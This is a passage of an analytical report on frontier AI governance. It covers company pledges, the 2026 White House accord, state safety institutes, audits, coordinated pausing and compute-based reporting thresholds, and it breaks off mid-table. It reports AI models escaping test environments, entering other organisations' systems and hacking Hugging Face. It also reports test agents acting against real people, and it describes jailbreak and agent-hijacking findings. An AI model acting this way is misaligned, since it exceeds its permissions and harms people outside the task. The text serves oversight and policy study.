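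Some developers also began to write down what they would do if a test went badly, which the White House text had not specified. Anthropic did so first, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The original version sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs, and each higher level required stronger security and stricter conditions for release. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the matching safeguards ready, the company was to pause until they were in place. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

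Such a policy is more useful than a general promise to test because it ties a test result to an action. Its weakness is that the company chooses the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy. The company may be tempted to rewrite it if a rival releases a product just when the policy would hold back its own.

Governments turned this practice into a shared promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to set its own thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, a stronger promise than any in the White House commitments. Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments. The others were xAI and six companies from France, South Korea,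 the United Arab Emirates and China, so the Seoul commitments also covered developers over whom Washington had much less influence.

### How well the companies kept their promises

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues from Brown, Harvard and Stanford published the first comprehensive check of the White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the White House text, and applied them to 16 companies, making 480 judgements. For example, they asked separately whether a company did internal red-teaming, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered every listed danger.

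A company scored a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Disagreement on a quarter of the items is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blamed much of it on the commitments' vague wording.

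The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The averages for the eight commitments were further apart:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
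| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights, which ranks last with either one. The abstract reports 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the results section reports 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the zeros but a chart shows with full marks.

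The high score for watermarking is misleading because companies that make no audio or image models received those points automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, which is still the highest score for any commitment. Many of these companies follow a common industry standard for labelling content.

A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because it means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have kept its promise without telling anyone, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done. Companies have an especially good reason not to describe in detail how they secure model weights, since this would help a thief. The weight security commitment also barely applies to some companies, because they develop few models of their own or, like Meta, release the weights of their main models.

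But this excuse is weaker for some commitments than for others. The public reporting commitment was a promise to publish, so missing evidence comes close to a broken promise, at least for models that the scope clause covered. Only five of the 16 companies earned the point for reporting their safety evaluations. The excuse is similarly weak for the commitment to reward outside reports, because a bounty attracts reports only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty programme as evidence of compliance but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Even on weight security, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so a developer can evidently disclose something without exposing its defences.

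The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The scoring favours forum members a little because one indicator depends largely on membership, but that indicator is worth only one point in 30 and cannot explain a gap this large. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were better suited to the existing business of the first group of signatories.

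The paper's scores are better evidence of what companies disclose than of the White House's influence, and they may reveal little about whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies publish what their models can do, for example, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. The paper also summarises an earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who relied on the companies' own answers a year after the first signing. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

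Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. The White House text mentions "protecting children" without explaining what that requires. Meta earned the point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.
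- **Fit the company.** A firm that trains frontier models should make different promises from one that builds products on other people's models. The White House took this approach in 2024 with a set of pledges on sexual abuse images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties.
- **Let the public check.** Companies could, for example, publish a report after six months on what they had done about each promise, and whether they would have done it anyway.

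The last recommendation would be the easiest for the companies to follow, and it would have resolved many of the study's uncertain scores of zero. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its commitments to its actions, though the researchers did not always agree that those actions were enough.

### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' 2023 commitments in place. His own administration turned to voluntary commitments after a series of incidents in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

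Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was the main author of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg sent a draft around, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support for it. Trump signed the accord on 29 September, about a week after the dinner, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" in the title refers to AI in general. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the leaders agreed the accord, but neither company signed it, although both had signed the 2023 voluntary commitments.

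The text of the accord, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
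2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before those models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The second and fourth layers address this problem. If a company's safety team reports to independent directors, its managers will find such a warning harder to ignore.

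The accord set no deadlines at first. In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on the first deadlines.

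By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

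The accord corrects some of the faults of the 2023 commitments. Its controls apply during training, so they cover the unreleased models that caused much of the trouble in 2026, whereas the 2023 promise to red-team concerned public releases. It is also better targeted, because most signatories train frontier models and all four layers are meaningful for companies that do. Its deadlines are more precise than anything in the 2023 text, since whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 is a yes-or-no question. A government body also now meets the companies to ask about progress, which was nobody's job after July 2023.

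The accord is much weaker on what the auditor has to check. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues more broadly in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The minimum standards due in January could help, but they are internal, and the White House statement does not require them to be the same across companies. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

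The accord is in one way a step back for the public. In 2023 the companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, but none of the accord's four layers requires them to publish anything. Of the tasks set in December, only the plan for technical controls must be announced. Anyone who repeated the Wang study on the accord would probably get the same doubtful zeros. The four layers also don't cover watermarks, bounties or bias.

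The accord still has no stated penalty. LaCasse noted in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody has announced what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC, which can sometimes use consumer-protection law against a company that misleads the public about its promises. The FTC's chairman did, however, then get a leading role on the task force.

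Britain got its own set of promises the same week. The Dumfries House Principles are named after the Scottish house where King Charles had gathered developers and others two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted the ten principles. Signatories including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans should stay in control of it. Other principles concern fairness, human dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are broader than even the vaguest of the 2023 commitments, and are probably more valuable as a public agreement by the companies that humans must keep control than as a way to check whether humans do.

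### The case for and against pledges

The best argument for pledges is speed. In 2023, the White House went from its first meeting with the company heads to a signed text in less than three months, and the 2026 accord took about a week. The EU's AI Act took more than two years to go from proposal to provisional deal. Models improve every few months, so even a weak pledge may do more good than a strong law that comes three years later.

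Pledges are also flexible. Companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal, and governments can learn which work before they write a rule. This matters for frontier AI because nobody yet knows the best way to test a model or protect its weights. Anthropic tried its safety levels without needing a regulator's permission, and within eight months 16 companies had agreed to publish similar frameworks. One set of pledges can also apply in several countries with different laws.

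Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that the 2026 accord is in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

The case against voluntary commitments is that they depend on the goodwill of the companies that make them. Nobody can tell whether a company has kept its pledge if compliance isn't monitored, and the company loses little by breaking it if there is no penalty. Vague wording also lets a company deny that it has broken a pledge. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can create the illusion of serious action when a company has changed nothing. If this persuades lawmakers that they can wait to act, the public could be worse off than with no promise. A developer that delays a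 model to test it thoroughly may also lose customers to one that does not, and a promise that binds only its signatories cannot prevent this.

Voluntary pledges led to a forum, a set of published safety policies and some agreements on government testing, all before any American law required them. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, concluded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. That conclusion is too strong given what the pledges achieved. But these gains came mostly from companies already inclined to make them, and a pledge does much less to constrain other companies.

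Supporters also describe pledges as a step towards law, but the American record is poor. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the commitments would lead to regulation or obstruct it. Biden issued an executive order within months, but Trump revoked it, and Congress has still not written the commitments into law. In 2026 the vice president presented working with AI companies as preferable to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The purpose of a pledge had changed since 2023, when the White House called its commitments a first step towards binding rules.

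According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Those who welcomed it disagree about how much remains to be done. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were already accepting responsibility. The Senate's talks on a safety bill had already stalled by the day of the signing, so the accord did not cause the deadlock in Congress. However, it gives opponents of a bill a reason to wait, at least until the companies' first deadline on 31 December.

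## Testing by government institutes and outside auditors

Outsiders were testing frontier models before six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to ARC Evals, a nonprofit testing team now called METR, which looked for dangerous abilities. Anthropic did the same with Claude and Claude 2. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) reports that ARC Evals concluded the versions it tested did not have such abilities. Both companies had chosen to invite the testers and could have ignored them. In November 2023 Britain and the United States founded state institutes to do this work, though neither institute can stop a release. The American one had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

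### The reasoning of May 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explained why frontier models needed a new kind of test. Its 21 contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers already tested their models for bias and accuracy, but very few tests covered risks of this size.

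"Model evaluation for extreme risks" calls for two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause extreme harm. The paper lists nine abilities to look for: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, situational awareness, and spreading copies of itself. Alignment evaluations measure whether the model tends to use such abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

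Their rule of thumb is that a developer should assume the worst about intentions and treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, supposing a terrorist used it or it had harmful aims of its own. This default is sensible because abilities are easier to measure than tendencies. A model that can tell a test from real use, which is part of the eighth ability on the list, might behave well only in the test.

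Testing would start before training and continue after release, as in the example of the licensed model Kestrel. If the results are worrying, the developer can delay or stop the training run, change the method or train a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues warned against changes that only improve the test score. They also suggested that industry standards or the law could set a minimum period for testing before release, so that companies could not squeeze the tests into the last few days before a launch.

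Shevlane and colleagues saw "no substitute" for the developer's own tests, since its staff know the model best and have the fullest access. They also wanted outside researchers to study the model and independent auditors to judge whether it was safe to release. They thought a developer in a mature system might need approval from an auditor or regulator before a risky training run. The suggestion is striking because so many of the group worked for leading developers. Neither Britain nor the United States has adopted it.

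In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British government argued for state testing on the grounds that companies' tests vary in quality and outsiders cannot verify the results. It also said that some tests require secrets that only governments hold. For example, a tester has to know the correct answer to judge whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon.

### How an institute tests a model

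Britain's AI Safety Institute cannot test every model, so it picks those most likely to be dangerous, judging by training compute and how many people will be able to use them. It described its methods three months after it opened (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

Testers first need access from the developer. At its simplest, this means sending the model prompts over the internet and reading its answers, as a customer would. That is enough to test the safeguards but not the model's underlying abilities, because a model that refuses to explain how to culture a virus may still be able to do so. Developers therefore often give the American institute versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). Any dangerous abilities found in these versions show testers what an attacker would gain by breaking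 the public version's safeguards.

The tests begin with automated question sets, which are broad but rough. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Human experts use the results to decide where to look when they start red-teaming. In early work with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

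Uplift studies compare what people can do with a model and what they can do with existing tools such as web search. They are the best evidence about misuse, but they need volunteers and time. In one of the institute's first studies, with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts scored how well models did on each step of a cyberattack, but no group of people attempted the same steps unaided. The study's conclusion that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks is therefore an informed guess.

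In agent tests, testers give the model tools and a goal. METR told one agent to steal a student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. Since the break-ins of 2026, testers have also had to worry about containing the model.

The institute gives the developer feedback but does not guarantee its accuracy. It keeps its methods secret to prevent manipulation of the results, and it publishes only some of its findings, leaving out trade secrets and national security matters. The secrecy is reasonable, but when the institute does not publish a result, the public cannot tell whether the model passed or did badly.

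After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model. The British institute does not declare any system safe, takes no responsibility for release decisions and describes itself as a "secondary check". If a model does badly, the company may have promised in its own safety policy to hold it back, and it may fear the publicity if the result leaks. British and American law give the institutes no stronger means of preventing a release.

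### The Bletchley Park summit

The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* notes that the taskforce's purpose stayed the same throughout.

On 12 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Priority access could mean getting a model ahead of others but only after its release, and Sunak did not specify which models the promise covered or how long the testers would have.

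Sunak then invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War, for a summit on 1 and 2 November. The summit produced two main documents, and the lists of participants differ:

| Document | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | None |
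| Statement on safety testing, 2 November | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI |

New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or lose control of them. They said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous abilities. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, while each country made its own policy. The declaration is not binding, and its main value is that China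 and the United States accepted the same description of the danger.

In the statement *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised that they have an increasing role in making sure outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testers and to share results, where it was safe, with other countries where a model would be used. The statement covers national security and mentions cooperation between governments with "aligned interests", which probably explains why China is not on the list.

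The British government overstated the change when it presented this as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to the companies, which Sunak said should not "mark their own homework". The statement is the chair's summary of a meeting, and it records no promise by any company to hand over a particular model, no deadline and no consequence for failing a test. It also gives the main role to the country where a model is developed, which for most of the companies on the list was the United States, regardless of the testing capacity Britain built.

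Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the second day of the summit, with the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind as early partners. The American government founded an institute of the same name that week, inside NIST. The American institute's first budget, in March 2024, was $10 million. This was far less than the British taskforce had started with, although most frontier developers are American.

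### What the institutes obtained

By early February 2024 the British institute had about two dozen researchers and had begun testing models before release. But in April Politico reported that many companies had still not given it access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules. A company planning a worldwide launch has good reason to avoid two sets of tests, but the promise Sunak announced in June 2023 was not conditional on common rules. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to work together and to carry out at least one joint test.

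Access improved once the terms were in writing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their reports in November and December. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. In the test of Claude, publicly known tricks got past the safeguards in most cases. Both reports came out after the models had gone on sale, so they could inform customers but came too late to inform a public debate about whether to release the models.

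The clearest benefit so far has been finding faults that developers can fix. According to CyberScoop, work with NIST showed that an attacker could exploit two weaknesses in an OpenAI agent, which the company's engineers had noticed but thought useless to an attacker. By combining them with a known trick for hijacking AI agents, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

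British testers have also measured how long it takes them to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Yet they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Having to spend several hours would put off a casual user but is a small obstacle for a determined criminal group.

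Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and many observers took this as a sign that it would drop ethical questions such as bias. The institute had been working on these questions a year earlier. In one experiment, a model advised a teenager interested in French and history to become a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Its new tasks include defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and its risk testing focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In October 2026 it changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

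Testing continued after the change of government in Washington and has expanded. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST announced that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. CAISI evaluates some models that developers have never released, and officials can run tests in classified facilities. The institutes have much more access than they did in early 2024, though any developer can still decline to take part.

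Foreign developers are harder to deal with. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes jointly tested its hacking abilities and found that it trailed the leading American models, according to the AI Security Institute. If they had found that it led those models, they would have had at most 11 days to persuade a company outside their jurisdiction to keep the weights private.

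Testing has also caused an incident, which the British institute disclosed itself. During a routine test of hacking abilities there, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October 2026, three American agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. One is to verify and strengthen an agent's containment before it resumes work.

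### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a multi-step process and gives the NSA, an intelligence agency, a leading role in testing commercial AI.

Officials develop classified benchmarks for how well a model can hack, and the director of the NSA uses them to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision during development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days end with the release to partners,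 the public may have to wait longer.

Every step is voluntary. The order expressly bars using this part to require a license, preclearance or permit for new models. An NSA tester who finds that a model can hack into banks may warn the developer, but cannot use the order to block the model's release.

Trump's advisers had considered allowing more than 30 days of access. A draft in May allowed up to 90, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed the order in late May, after it had already invited executives to a signing. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and some red-teaming, but it is short for an uplift study, which requires recruiting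 participants and giving them time to work.

The benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet the definition, leaving CAISSI and the developer to find that danger in their own tests. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, because the criteria are secret. They also expected foreign companies to hesitate before submitting models to an American spy agency, and thought that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary rules.

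Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline at the start of August, but the White House declined to publish it. On 4 August it went over a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers had to guess at the thresholds and the choice of trusted partners.

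The benchmarks are kept secret for good reason, since a published hacking test would be easier to game and might help attackers. Hiding the rules on confidentiality, timing and early access is much harder to justify. Axios noted in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. Gary Marcus, who had testified in favor of creating an AI agency in 2023, wrote that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

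### What an external audit adds

The institutes report what a model can do and leave others to draw conclusions, whereas an external auditor has to decide whether the developer passes. An audit can also cover things that testing the model would not reveal, such as how many employees can copy the weights, or what happened the last time the safety team objected to a release. The September 2026 accord relies on such audits, but the profession hardly exists yet. Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of model auditors "under-developed" in 2023, and the British institute counted only a few private organisations testing the most advanced models.

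A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. A frontier developer could put even more pressure on an AI auditor, which would have few other possible clients.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested one way to weaken the link with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal level of pollution as legal, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar pool and let a government body assign the auditors.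 Rechecking their work would be harder than remeasuring a chimney's smoke, because a second auditor may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. The British institute wrote in 2024 that the testing of advanced AI had "virtually no established standards of best practice". Computer security has more developed standards, so an auditor can already give a useful opinion on how well a company protects its model weights. For dangerous abilities, the auditor may have nothing better than the company's own safety policy. As with the accord, the company would then be setting the standard it is judged by, though the audit could still reveal that it was breaking its own rules.

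The last difficulty is deciding how much the auditor may see. An auditor who can only send prompts may miss abilities that further training would bring out. Access to the weights, training records and internal messages would allow a far better audit, but it would also expose trade secrets and give thieves another organisation to attack. Working on the developer's premises and computers reduces that danger. The developer will probably also demand a confidentiality agreement, which could prevent the auditor from warning the public. It would be reasonable to require, at a minimum, that every audit include a public summary of what the auditor asked to see and what the company refused.

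### Coordinated pausing

Tests and audits do not determine what should happen after a bad result. A developer that stops work alone falls behind its rivals, who may be about to build a model with the same dangerous ability. In September 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed that all the developers should stop together.

One proposed scheme has five steps. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails the evaluation, its developer stops training it, does not release it and pauses work on similar models. Other developers learn of the result and pause their similar work. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Developers resume only when they have met safety thresholds set in advance.

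During a pause, companies would not only stop training but also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly build the same thing. They could not restrict access to models whose weights they had released, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participants not to publish the weights of frontier models at all. Meta, for example, would have had to change its strategy to join.

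This proposal has a clear advantage over the six-month pause in the March 2023 open letter, because a pause begins only when there is evidence of a specific danger and ends when developers have dealt with it. But Alaga and Schuett did not define what counts as failing or which models are "similar", and both questions would be very contentious with billions of dollars at stake. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. That is strong support for a company pausing its own work, but much weaker evidence that the experts would want its competitors to pause too.

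Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public.
2. Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
3. Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

The voluntary version is the easiest to start and to abandon. It also gives companies a reason not to test thoroughly, since work stops only if someone finds a danger. A shared auditor would help, because it would run the same tests on every participant and could notify them all at once. Alaga and Schuett also suggested protecting whistleblowers and giving an outside body the right to read documents and interview staff.

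Antitrust law is the biggest legal obstacle. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply, and a joint promise to stop developing and selling models looks very much like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that the ban protected public safety.

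Alaga and Schuett thought a third party could avoid some of these concerns. Competitors that shared an auditor would not need to exchange sensitive information directly. But they would still have agreed to stop work at the same signal, so a shared auditor does more to solve the problem of sharing information than that of restricting supply. A legal duty to pause would largely remove the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with each other. However, Congress would have to pass a stronger law than any it has yet agreed on for frontier AI.

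## Duties to report to government and compute thresholds

The president could impose a duty to report without a new act of Congress, unlike a legal duty to pause, because an old law already let him demand information from industry. President Biden used that law on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what their tests had found. It was the first federal duty aimed specifically at frontier developers, and it lasted less than 15 months.

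### What the executive order required

The law was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes as giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Presidents have mostly used it to get factories to make what the armed forces need. It also lets the Department of Commerce survey companies about what they produce. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

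Applying a law about weapons production to chatbots stretched the law less than it may seem, because the order used the part of the Act that lets the government ask questions and did not claim a power to approve or stop a model. The order's duty resembled the first step of the licensing process described earlier, in which Kestrel's developer registers a training run, but the order included none of the later steps.

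According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the duty fell on companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. This meant a general-purpose model that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible given how easily testers were getting past them. The companies had to report on three subjects, and keep the information up to date:

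- **Training.** They had to describe current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights.** They had to state who owned and who held the model weights, and what physical and digital security guarded them.
- **Red-teaming.** They had to give the results of red-team tests based on guidance from NIST, and explain what they had done to meet safety objectives.

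NIST had not yet written that guidance. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself.

Under a separate duty, anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster (a set of linked machines in one data centre) had to report its location and computing power. The section also required Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

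The secretary of commerce was to define which models and clusters the duty covered and to update the definition regularly. Until then, the order's own thresholds applied. The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI and had internal networks faster than 100 gigabits per second.

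### Working out a model's training compute

A simple rule gives a good estimate of the compute needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

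A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-sixteenth of the order's limit. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶, just over the limit. Meta published all the figures needed to check the rule against Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, the figure Meta reported.

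The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Many models, including Llama 3.1, fall between the two thresholds, so the EU's presumption covers them but the American trigger did not.

| Model or limit | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
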